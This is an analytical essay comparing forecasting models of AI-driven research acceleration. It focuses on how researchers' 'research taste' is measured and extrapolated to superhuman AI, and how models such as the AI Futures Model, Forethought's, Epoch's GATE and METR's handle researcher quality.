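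In October 2026, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published the TasteVal results and put them into the AI Futures Model. This raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation used the rate at which AI's taste had improved relative to its general capabilities since December 2025, which was more than three times the earlier rate. It also assumed that taste improves as quickly in real AI research as on TasteVal's tasks, which run on a single chip and give fast, clear feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn present the result as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The true effect would be smaller if skills that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve more slowly.

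A test like this could eventually replace the ratio in the condition for a taste-only singularity. TasteVal measures taste by how much compute a researcher saves, so it can track how fast AI's taste doubles without placing AI on a human scale. With a reliable measurement of *m*, a forecaster could judge whether progress will accelerate without knowing how much one SD is worth. The ratio would still determine how good an SIAR has to be. An SIAR has about 51 times the median researcher's taste at a ratio of 3.7, and 244 times at 6.25. With *m* fixed by measurement, a larger ratio would delay the SIAR, because AI would need more doublings of taste to reach that level.

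## Placing AI systems on a scale of human researchers

On the AI Futures Model's scale, the best of 1,000 human researchers is about 3 SDs above the median, and a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is more than 9. To value research taste at that height, forecasters extend a pattern from human researchers to AI. The extension depends on four claims:

1. Among human researchers, each SD of taste multiplies the value of a person's experiments by the same factor.
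2. The best human researchers are well below the highest taste that is possible.
3. Above the best human, each further SD keeps multiplying value by that factor.
4. AI systems fit on the same scale, and forecasters can estimate how fast they move along it.

Any of these assumptions could fail while the others hold. For example, AI systems could become far more capable than the best human researcher, but each SD above that level could be worth much less than one within the human range.

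### Equal steps among human researchers

Lifland's 12-person survey is the only direct check on the human part of the scale. It compared the value of a standard deviation near the top with the value of one across the whole range from the median to the top. The ratio would be 1 if every standard deviation had the same value, and it was 1.01 or 0.95, depending on the assumed number of researchers.

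This check is easy to pass because the range from the median to the top includes the range from the 90th percentile to the top, so it partly compares a quantity with itself. Suppose a respondent thinks the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median's taste and someone at the 90th percentile has twice the median's taste. The multiplier per SD is then 18% smaller above the 90th percentile than below it, but Lifland's comparison gives 0.92, a shortfall of only 8%. To match a lognormal curve exactly, the respondent would have to answer 1.7 instead of 2 for the 90th percentile, a distinction few people could make when judging their colleagues.

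So the survey is evidence against a sharp bend in the human range, but it can't rule out a gentle one.

### How much room there is above the best researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that experiment selection could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans, because they see no sharp drop in returns at the top of the human range and no reason to think that humans are near the limits of general intelligence. The forecasts require far less improvement than this. An SIAR is two median-to-best gaps above the best researcher. If each gap multiplies research taste by 3.7, an SIAR's taste is about 14 times as good as the best researcher's (3.7²). A thousandfold improvement would take more than five such gaps.

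Kokotajlo and Lifland use Lindy's law to estimate how much better than today's top researchers a human researcher could be. The law is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has, so a pyramid that has stood for millennia will probably stand for millennia more. By analogy, they guess that the best researcher humanity could ever produce is about as far above today's top researchers as those are above their more ordinary peers. With a thousand Earths, or a million, there would be someone perhaps 10 times better than the best researcher alive, who could make the same progress with a tenth of the experimental resources. They loosely equate this person's taste with an SIAR's, and call the argument highly speculative.

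The AI Futures Model's own curve gives a much smaller number. If one Earth has 1,000 researchers, a million Earths have a billion. The best of a billion is 6.0 SDs above the median, compared with 3.1 for the best of 1,000, and the extra 2.9 SDs give that researcher about 3.4 times as much research taste. The best researcher from a thousand Earths would have about twice the taste of the best from one. Finding someone with 10 times the taste would take more than 100 trillion Earths.

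For a million Earths to improve the best researcher tenfold, the top-to-median ratio would have to be about 12, or the distribution would need a longer upper tail than a lognormal one. A tenfold gain amounts to 47% for every tenfold increase in population, whereas on the lognormal curve the first such increase improves the best researcher by 30% and the sixth by only 18%. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research taste as heavy-tailed. But if the tail is long enough to give a tenfold gain, SDs near the top are worth more than SDs near the median, and the equal steps in the AI Futures Model are wrong.

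The Lindy argument also depends on who counts as an ordinary peer. In the AI 2027 survey, the best and the median researcher at a leading AI company differ by a factor of 3.25, so another gap of that size falls well short of a factor of 10. The argument reaches 10 only if the ordinary peer is the median AI researcher worldwide. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the gap between that researcher and a leading company's best is a factor of 10 to 33.

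AI Futures Project uses the same rule of thumb more cautiously elsewhere. A footnote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, evidence covering 3 SDs of research taste would support extrapolating another 3 SDs, only half the distance from the best researcher to an SIAR.

The more modest claim, that research taste can exceed the best living researcher's, is better supported. The best living researcher's taste depends partly on how many people happen to be alive, so it would be a strange coincidence if it were also the highest possible. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that possible minds vary far more than possible humans do, since AI developers can change the size of the brain, its architecture and how it learns. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until it is too deep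 to stand, then wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

AI could also stop improving before it reaches any ceiling on taste. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that progress goes to infinity in simplified models of an intelligence explosion but has to level off in reality, and that diminishing returns or regulation could slow it long before then. By default, Epoch AI's GATE model caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level. At 1.35 SDs for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a 10,000-fold gain adds 5.4 SDs. That would take an AI from the median researcher's level to 2.3 SDs above the best researcher, with 2.7 times the best researcher's taste. Under that cap, further gains would require more training compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the cap far too low, and Davidson's 2023 model allows a trillionfold gain.

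### Equal steps beyond the best researcher

Most of an SIAR's value is extrapolated, as in Kwa's example of someone nine SDs above the median. An SIAR has about 51 (3.7³) times the median researcher's taste. One factor of 3.7 comes from comparing real people, and the other two, which multiply to 13.7, come from assuming that the pattern continues. No human data can test that assumption, because only about one person in 10^20 would be as good as an SIAR.

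Small departures from equal steps have large effects over this distance. In the table, the best of 1,000 researchers always has 3.7 times the median's taste, but the gain from each SD, on a logarithmic scale, can shrink or grow by 10% from one SD to the next. The middle column shows what Lifland's survey comparison would give in each case.

| Gain from each SD, compared with the one below | Survey comparison | SIAR's taste as a multiple of the best researcher's |
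|---|---|---|
| 10% smaller | 0.97 | 5 |
| The same | 1.00 | 14 |
| 10% larger | 1.03 | 61 |

The survey's twelve answers are too few to distinguish 0.97 from 1.03, so they are consistent with an SIAR 5 times as good as the best researcher and with one 61 times as good.

The AI Futures Model's upper limit on taste doesn't narrow this range much. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the limits of intelligence slow progress somewhat but usually don't greatly affect the time to ASI. If the model overvalues the standard deviations just above the best human, the upper limit does little to correct the error, because AI crosses them long before it nears that limit.

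There is also an argument that returns to skill grow above the human range. A brilliant human researcher shares the field with others who are almost as good and who find many of the same ideas. An AI better than everyone would easily find ideas that were nearly impossible for anyone before it, so nobody would have used them yet. Similarly, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, could study for billions of years and never play as well as the best computer programs, so no amount of extra human effort equals the programs' skill.

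Chess shows that effort can't always replace ability, but it doesn't show how much a better research idea is worth. The argument about unused ideas is also weaker for a company that runs thousands of copies of the same AI. The copies would all find the same newly accessible ideas, and once they had used the best ones, the company would need a better AI to find more.

Researchers could look for growing returns within the human range by comparing the best person with others near the top. On the AI Futures Model's curve, the best of 1,000 researchers has only 1.4 times the taste of the tenth best. If people who knew both researchers thought the best was two or three times as good, this would suggest that each SD is worth more near the top. The published survey results don't include that comparison.

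If taste stopped improving at the human level, AI could still transform research, though probably later. METR's simpler model leaves out superhuman taste, and its assumptions are deliberately conservative. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Kwa therefore suspects that extremely powerful AI will arrive even without superhuman taste. The AI Futures Model's faster forecasts, in which superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031, depend on such taste.

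### Borrowing the taste slope from other skills

A forecaster needs a starting point and a rate of improvement to place AI on the human scale. AI Futures Project based its rate on how quickly AI had crossed the human range in other skills.

In simplified form, the calculation compares how much effective compute AI needed to match the median person at a skill with how much it needed to match the best. If matching the best of 1,000 people took 200 times as much compute as matching the median, AI gained 3.09 standard deviations over 2.3 tenfold increases in compute, or about 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The forecaster then assumes that research taste improves at a similar rate.

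This method may overestimate how quickly AI crosses the human range, because it can only measure speed on skills in which AI has already crossed much of that range. It leaves out skills in which AI has stayed below the median for years. Halving the slope would square the increase in effective compute that AI needs to get from the median researcher to an SIAR, raising it from about 7.5 million-fold to 56 trillion-fold.

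Research taste may also be harder to train than the skills with good records. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress in three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these areas, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. This difference affects the taste slope only if AI gained more skill from each increase in effective compute. If effective compute grew faster instead, AI would cross the human range in less time with the same slope.

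Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest ways to train research skills, such as having an AI replicate a paper, predict an experiment's result, or predict the breakthroughs of the six months after its training data ends. They acknowledge that reliable answers are hard to get for such tasks, but point out that AI has learned to code even though no simple test can establish whether code does what a scientist intended.

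They were also unsure how large the gap between AI's coding ability and its research taste would be. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already match the best researchers, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They gave a 30% chance that closing the gap would require new scientific ideas as well as engineering, perhaps because research is much harder to evaluate than code.

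The starting point is another judgement. AI 2027 assumed that a superhuman coder would have the taste of a researcher at the company's 25th percentile, which is about three-quarters of the median's taste on the AI Futures Model's curve. Kokotajlo checked the newer model at the point when its AIs make coding about 10 times faster, which was May 2030 with his settings. The AIs then had the taste of a median AI company researcher, which sounded about right to him. The model therefore matches its builder's intuition, but both could be wrong.

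### What tests of taste can measure

TASTE, the benchmark built from AI safety researchers' scores, directly tests one part of an AI's taste by having it predict which of two proposals a researcher strongly preferred. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals in response to 45 questions, which they derived mostly from real proposals by human researchers.

The AI models, released between about October 2025 and August 2026, scored from 41% to 60%, compared with 77% for human experts. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model Baig and colleagues judged to be above chance, though narrowly. It scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at maximum effort.

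Some of the models' errors seem to come from misunderstanding the task. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models, but the models often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

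A score on TASTE can't be converted directly into a value per experiment. Suppose that the researchers' preferences are correct, and that both the judge's scores and the logarithm of the proposals' value follow bell curves. If a judge picks the better of two proposals with probability *p*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the proposals' value is

sin(π(*p* − ½)).

This gives correlations of 0.75 for the experts and 0.31 for Fable 5. A perfect judge choosing from 14 proposals would typically pick one whose value is about 1.7 SDs above the average. Multiplying 1.7 by each correlation gives 1.28 SDs for the experts and 0.53 for Fable 5.

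The value of this difference depends on how much the proposals vary in value. If each SD doubles a proposal's value, the experts' choice is worth 1.7 times as much as Fable 5's. If each SD multiplies the value by ten, the experts' choice is worth 5.6 times as much. The test scores are the same in both cases, and TASTE doesn't measure the variation in value because nobody carried out the proposals.

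TASTE would also be a poor test of superhuman taste, because its answer key consists of human opinions. If the researchers who set the answers and those who checked them are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means each group is right about 87% of the time. An AI with perfect taste would then score about 87%, only 10 points above the researchers who checked the answers, because it would lose points wherever the answer key was wrong.

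Sherburn's TasteVal avoids the conversion problem because it measures compute saved. If its experts resemble the median researcher in the AI Futures Model, the top AI score of 2.3 times the expert baseline is about 2 SDs above the median, or roughly the best of 40 researchers. But AI models were barely above chance at judging proposals in TASTE, and the best attempts in Owen and Bye's open-ended test fell far short of the human technique. The tests used different models, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, an AI may be better than most researchers at designing experiments for a given problem but worse at deciding which problem to study. It would then have no single position on the scale.

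### Taste that goes out of date

The AI Futures Model makes AI's research taste depend on effective compute. A comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that taste is instead a set of rough rules for predicting which experiments will be informative. Researchers learn these rules by running experiments or studying other people's. The rules work less well as the field moves on to new methods and larger models, so researchers have to keep learning just to maintain their taste.

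On this view, an AI could gain a lot at first by reading every textbook and interviewing every expert, but that knowledge would go out of date too. It would then have to run many more experiments, learn more from each one, or think longer before choosing. The comment's author expects the returns from longer thinking to diminish quickly. Running more experiments uses compute, the resource that better taste is supposed to save.

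Running more experiments might not improve an AI's research taste in the long run. Suppose the AI learns a fixed amount from each experiment, and each unit of progress makes a fixed share of its existing taste obsolete. If a company runs ten times as many experiments, its AI learns ten times as fast, but at the same level of taste the field also advances ten times as fast. The AI's taste therefore becomes obsolete ten times as fast and settles at the same level as before. To raise that level, the AI has to learn more from each experiment or learn lessons that stay useful for longer.

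The forecasts don't estimate how quickly research taste goes out of date. Tying taste to effective compute is a reasonable simplification if good judgement about experiments mostly carries over from one generation of methods to the next. Otherwise, AI could match the best researchers on today's problems but fall behind them as its own discoveries change the field.

Human taste would also change. Another comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out that researchers with AI coders can run more experiments and get feedback sooner, so they develop taste faster. That could raise the median where the scale starts. But much faster progress could lower it, because people might not be able to keep up. At 25 times today's pace, a researcher who took two weeks off would miss what is now almost a year of progress.

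## Researcher quality as extra labour, or left out, in the Davidson and Epoch models

The AI Futures Model has a separate variable for research taste, measured on its own scale. In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden instead estimate how many extra researchers would help as much as a given gain in ability, then treat the gain as if those researchers had joined the company. Davidson's 2023 model, Epoch AI's GATE and METR's simpler model leave out researcher quality.

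### Better researchers as more researchers

Forethought's model tracks a single quantity called software. Software doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. Better algorithms can also make each copy smarter or faster. Davidson and Houlden count such a gain as one doubling of software if it speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies would.

In the comments on Forethought's paper, Davidson illustrated the conversion by assuming that making every researcher one standard deviation (SD) more productive helps as much as tripling their number, that tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and that every further SD has the same effect. Making every researcher two SDs more productive is then equivalent to having 9 times as many, which makes progress 2.25 times as fast. Raising them all to 3.1 SDs above the median, the level of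 the best of 1,000 researchers, is equivalent to having about 30 times as many and makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. At the level of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), the equivalent is about 26,000 times as many researchers, and progress is about 43 times as fast.

Davidson accepts that two assumptions behind this are unrealistic. The first is that enough ordinary researchers could replace a genius. In the illustration, a genius who makes progress 10 times as fast is equivalent to about 510 times as many average researchers, but in reality perhaps no number of them would be enough. The second is that extra workers never stop helping. Each tripling of the workforce makes progress 1.5 times as fast, even when the company already has millions of copies with little left to do.

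Davidson hopes that the errors roughly cancel. Most of the extra "workers" represent gains in ability, so it doesn't matter that a real crowd of that size would be useless. If the errors cancel, the model ends up making the same assumption as the AI Futures Model, that each SD of ability multiplies progress by the same factor.

The number of equivalent workers is much less certain than the gain in pace. At the median values in Forethought's paper, multiplying the number of parallel workers by *N* multiplies the pace of progress by *N*^0.3. Making progress 3.7 times as fast then takes about 78 times as many workers (3.7^(1/0.3)). But Forethought's range for the exponent is 0.15 to 0.6, and across that range the multiple falls from about 6,000 to 9. The exponent cancels out if a forecaster uses the same one to convert a gain into workers and back again, but it affects the result when the original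 estimate is a number of workers. For example, Davidson and Houlden expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. At the median exponent, that means more than 2.8 times the pace, but at 0.15 it could mean as little as 1.7 times.

One commenter on Forethought's paper objected that data on human-level researchers can't show what superhuman ones would do, because a few months into an intelligence explosion, AI might be making advances that no number of people could make in the same time. Another disliked combining so many things into one number, and wanted at least to separate the efficiency of AI from its quality. The second objection is harder to answer, because a company could double its software by running twice as many copies or by making each copy better, and the model treats the two as interchangeable even if the resulting researchers are very different.

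### How quality enters *r*

The conversion affects the forecast mainly through *r*, which in this model is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought starts from an Epoch AI analysis of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Forethought then makes five adjustments.

| Step | *r* after the step |
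|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over research (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is for quality. If a company doubles its training efficiency, it can train a model with twice the effective compute. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of parallel copies would be as useful as that better model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden put more weight on the experiments and chose 2.

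Differences between human workers influence Forethought's forecast, but only as the less trusted of two sources for the quality adjustment. The final *r* is proportional to that adjustment, because the last step removes about 30% of *r* and the other steps multiply it. An adjustment of 2 gives an *r* of 1.2, so *r* is 0.6 times the adjustment. The human studies alone would give an *r* of 1.5, and the machine-learning experiments alone would give 1.02, almost exactly the point at which progress neither speeds up nor slows down. With no quality adjustment, *r* would be 0.6 and progress would slow down.

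Davidson and Houlden reach a different conclusion in an appendix, where they count only gains in the efficiency of running AI, not gains in capability. They estimate that *r* is between 1 and 2, so they think it is still fairly likely to be above 1. But this estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments at the bottom of the table, which together reduce *r* from 4 to 1.2. Reducing the appendix's range by the same proportion gives 0.3 to 0.6. So on Forethought's median figures, progress on a fixed supply of chips speeds up only because better AI is worth more than the extra copies that the same efficiency gain could provide.

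### From *r* to years of progress

Forethought's pseudocode shows how much depends on *r*. Software used to double every three months, and the median initial speed-up is 8, so the first doubling takes 0.375 months. The length of each doubling is then multiplied by

2^(0.3 × (1/*r* − 1)).

Meanwhile, *r* falls steadily and reaches zero when software is as good as it can get. By the median estimate, that limit is 11 years of normal AI progress away. Software doubles four times a year and accounts for half of normal progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight software doublings, and the limit is 88 doublings away. The table shows the result for the three values of *r* that Forethought simulates, with every other input at its median.

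| Starting *r* | Length of second doubling (first = 1) | Years of normal AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 4.4 |
| 2.4 | 0.89 | 10 |

At an *r* of 2.4, more than nine of the ten years of progress come in the first four months, after which software is close to its limit. At 1.2, progress accelerates only slightly before *r* falls below 1, so most of the gain over normal progress comes from the initial speed-up. Across its full range of inputs, Forethought gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten do.

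The quality adjustment also affects the starting speed. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency doubles every six months, but shorten this to three months for software because better AI is worth more than extra copies. Without either use of the adjustment, *r* starts at 0.6, the first doubling takes 0.75 months, and a year of normal progress equals only four doublings. The first year then contains about two years of normal progress instead of 4.4.

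### What ten times the effective compute is worth

In the comments on Forethought's paper, Davidson checked the quality adjustment by calculating its effect for a tenfold increase in effective training compute, and found that research would go about 4 times as fast. This follows from the median values. A quality adjustment of 2 means that each doubling of effective compute is worth two doublings of the number of workers, so a tenfold increase is worth 100 times as many workers, and 100^0.3 is about 4.

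For comparison, Davidson combined AI 2027's survey of researchers with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute it takes to turn a weaker expert into a stronger one, and got a factor of only 2.2. Davidson called the discrepancy fairly big and thought the paper might give too much weight to gains in quality.

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI ability by about 1.2 SDs within a human profession, and also allows three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast. The 1.2 figure is based mostly on tests with known human scores. GPT-4 did about one SD better than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one SD better than the one before in competitive programming.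 The relationship between brain size and IQ suggests a much higher figure, 2 to 6 SDs.

Greenblatt estimates that the gap between the median employee and the few best researchers at an AI company is about 3 standard deviations (SDs) of the wider field. An increase of 1.2 SDs covers 40% of that gap. On a logarithmic scale, 40% of a 6.25-fold gap is a factor of 2.1 (6.25^0.4), close to Davidson's 2.2.

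Davidson first used AI 2027's figure of 2.5 and got a factor of about 1.5. A commenter pointed out that 2.5 is the gain from replacing a real company's mixed staff with the best researchers, whereas improving an AI that does all the research is like going from an all-median company to an all-best one. Davidson agreed and changed the figure to 6.25.

The correction also seems to resolve a puzzle that Davidson had noticed. The check implied that a company would gain less from doubling effective training compute than from running twice as many copies of its existing AI, which seemed wrong. With the median exponent of 0.3, running twice as many copies raises the pace by 23%. Doubling effective training compute raises it by 13% with the uncorrected factor of 1.5 per tenfold increase, but by 27% with the corrected factor of 2.2.

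Much of the remaining difference between 2.2 and 4 arises because the 2.2 leaves out the extra copies and extra speed that Greenblatt expects from the same tenfold increase. Using Forethought's median values, three times as many copies raise the pace by a factor of 1.39 (3^0.3), and a speed 1.25 times as high raises it by a factor of 1.12 (1.25^0.5). Including both brings 2.2 up to 3.4. Davidson made the same point without the arithmetic. The commenter who found the mistake thought 4 was within a reasonable range of uncertainty anyway.

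The AI Futures Model's December 2025 medians give a third figure. A tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or about 1.8.

| Source | Gain from ten times the effective compute | What the gain covers |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's median values | 4 | All gains in ability, converted into parallel workers |
| Davidson's check | 2.2 | Better researchers, including coding and engineering |
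| AI Futures Model | 1.8 | Research taste only |

These numbers are only roughly comparable because they measure different skills in different populations. Greenblatt's SDs describe a wide profession in which the median employee of an AI company is already 1.5 SDs above average, whereas the AI Futures Model measures SDs from the median researcher. The difference in skills matters more, since using AI 2027's ratio for taste (3.25) in Davidson's check would give about 1.6 (3.25^0.4), slightly below the AI Futures Model's figure instead of above it.

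The distinction matters because the figures lie on either side of a threshold. In the AI Futures Model, better taste alone makes progress accelerate if a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies taste by more than about 2.1 (10^0.315). A forecaster who entered Davidson's 2.2 would get a taste-only singularity, but only by counting coding improvements as taste improvements.

### Models with no term for quality

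The models that leave out researcher quality predict how much of the work AI can do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) links the effective compute in the largest training run to the share of tasks that AI can perform. In its best-guess case, training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks takes 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and training AI that can do all of them takes 10^36. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest. Automating half of research tasks makes research at least twice as fast, and up to eight times as fast if a company runs a very large number of AIs.

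Once AI can do every task, research labour in this model grows with the number of AIs that the available compute can run, though limited compute for experiments can still hold back software progress. Davidson lists the seven inputs that matter most for takeoff speed, and none of them measures researcher quality. They include the difficulty of training the AI, the returns to software research and the penalty for having many people work in parallel.

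One of the seven does allow a trade between quality and quantity. A company that can't yet train good enough AI can let a weaker one think for longer, for example by having it generate many answers and picking the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing the best of 100 solutions improved performance on mathematics problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. In the best-guess case, this trade brings full automation forward by about five years. However, it only makes up for a lack of ability and gives no extra credit to an AI better than the best human researcher.

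This model is therefore more informative about the approach to full automation than about what follows. Its median time from AI that could automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them is about three years. Davidson then expects superintelligence within a year, mainly because AI would multiply the labour going into software research more than tenfold. That argument depends on a very large number of capable researchers, and it holds even if the best are not far better than the median.

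Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the whole economy. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks and provides more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. Higher output then pays for more investment. Neither kind of automation involves comparing top and median researchers. Better AI can make digital workers cheaper to run and able to do more kinds of work, but the overview of *GATE* has no separate step in which they choose better experiments. Epoch AI lists as a limitation that the model treats algorithmic progress as a single dimension.

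In METR's simpler model, Kwa writes the rate of research as

(*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ,

where *L* is human labour, *f* is the fraction of tasks that AI has automated and *C* is compute. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute. People do only the tasks that AI can't, and AI is fast enough at the others that it never causes a delay. Automating 99% of tasks therefore makes labour 100 times as effective.

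The middle of Kwa's ranges implies an α of about 0.21, so automating 99% of the work, which multiplies labour by 100, makes research only about 2.6 times as fast (100^0.21). If the model included taste as a direct multiplier, replacing median taste with taste 3.7 times as good would speed up research more than that automation does. Matching the gain from taste with labour alone would take about 500 times the labour (3.7^(1/0.21)).

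Kwa left out research taste to keep the model simple. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, where taste accounts for about six. Without taste, the model has no second phase of takeoff, in which superhuman taste speeds up research after AI has taken over the coding. It also can't have a taste-only singularity, because its growth can become faster than exponential only if the growth of an input, such as compute, does too.

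### Why the position in the formula matters

Faster coding saves labour, while better choices of experiment save compute. If a model multiplies labour by a researcher's quality, it treats all improvements like faster coding, so a shortage of compute limits the gain. That limit doesn't apply if quality instead multiplies the value of each experiment, because improvements then work like better choices of experiment.

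An example shows how large the difference is. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight and that both start at 1. A standard formula for combining them is

research = (½ *L*^ρ + ½ *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ is the substitution exponent. At ρ = 1, extra labour can fully replace missing compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute. The further ρ falls below 0, the more a shortage of one input limits the value of the other.

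If labour becomes 3.7 times as good and ρ is −0.155, then 3.7^−0.155 is 0.816. Averaging this with 1 gives 0.908, and 0.908^(1/−0.155) is about 1.9. The last column repeats the calculation for an SIAR, which has about 51 times the median researcher's taste (3.7³).

| How quality enters | 3.7 times as good | 51 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies labour, ρ = −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Multiplies labour, ρ = −0.155 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
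| Multiplies the value of each experiment | 3.7 | 51 |

With an exponent of −2, even infinitely good labour could make research only 1.41 times as fast, and researchers who are 3.7 times as good provide nearly all of that speedup. With an exponent of −0.155, the limit is about 87 times, so better labour keeps speeding up research, but slowly. The choice of position matters far more for an SIAR than for the best human.

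According to METR, the AI Futures Model's median exponent for labour and compute is about −0.15, with a plausible range that includes 0. (The model also uses an exponent of −2, but for how well progress on some coding tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others.) METR's simpler model and Forethought's both use 0. When Kwa asked why the AI Futures Model doesn't, Lifland replied that an exponent of 0 would let infinite compute produce infinite progress even with fixed labour, which seems implausible. Kwa found this less implausible, and added that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 in the period that matters, too little for the choice to affect the results much.

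Data from AI companies hasn't settled the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the exponent from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline analysis, labour and compute were substitutes, so a company could make up for scarce chips with more or better labour. When they accounted for the growing size of the largest models, which makes frontier experiments need more compute each year, labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of chips would limit what extra labour could do. The result depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

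*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that compute bottlenecks reduce the returns to research labour about threefold, to below 1. It gives compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. With those weights, labour that is 3.7 times as good would make research about 1.5 times as fast (3.7^(1/3)). The essay proposes testing such assumptions, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

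Forethought's conversion can represent either kind of quality, depending on how a forecaster counts workers. Someone who does 3.7 times as much ordinary work counts as 3.7 workers, and a staff of such people speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5 (3.7^0.3). If a staff chooses experiments that are 3.7 times as valuable, it speeds up progress by a factor of 3.7, and each member counts as 78 workers. Studies of human productivity often measure the amount of work people do, so a forecaster who takes worker counts directly from them could badly undervalue taste.

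Multiplying progress directly by taste can also overstate the effect of taste. Forethought argues that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, so a company can run only a few. In Epoch AI's essay on researchers' pay, an imaginary company could run ten large experiments, and its top researcher learned something important from three of them. If all the insights are equally valuable, even perfect taste could only raise that number from three to ten, a gain of 3.3 times. Larger gains would require experiments that yield more insight or need less compute. The limit comes from how much a company can learn from each experiment, but it is tighter when the company can't run many.

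### How much depends on the gap between researchers

Epoch AI doubts that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on the gap between top and average researchers. In its essay on pay, it accepts that if pay reflected ability, simulating a top researcher could speed up progress far more than simulating an average one. But pay probably exaggerates the gap, and Epoch AI doesn't expect this to change the minds of people who believe in an intelligence explosion.

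The models without a quality term give some support to that view. Davidson's 2023 model and METR's simpler one both predict dramatic progress from automation and growing compute. Forethought's result depends on the value of more capable AI, but Forethought relies more on experiments with AI models than on differences between people. Someone who expects such progress could therefore accept a top-to-median ratio of 2 and keep most of the argument.

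AI Futures Project still has good reason to treat taste separately. It considers parallel workers an unnatural unit for taste, since a company with a fixed number of chips can't get better judgement by adding staff. Converting taste into workers also requires an uncertain exponent, which a direct estimate of taste avoids. The weakness of AI Futures Project's own unit is that someone has to judge how many times more valuable one researcher's experiments are than another's, and it relies on surveys for that.

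The disagreement matters most if the supply of chips stops growing. In METR's model, compute growth contributes more to research than labour growth does, so progress can continue without better research taste. With a fixed supply of chips, that source of growth disappears, and the more copies of an AI researcher there are, the less compute each one has. A forecaster who still expects acceleration must then assume either high returns to ordinary labour or researchers who get much more from each experiment.
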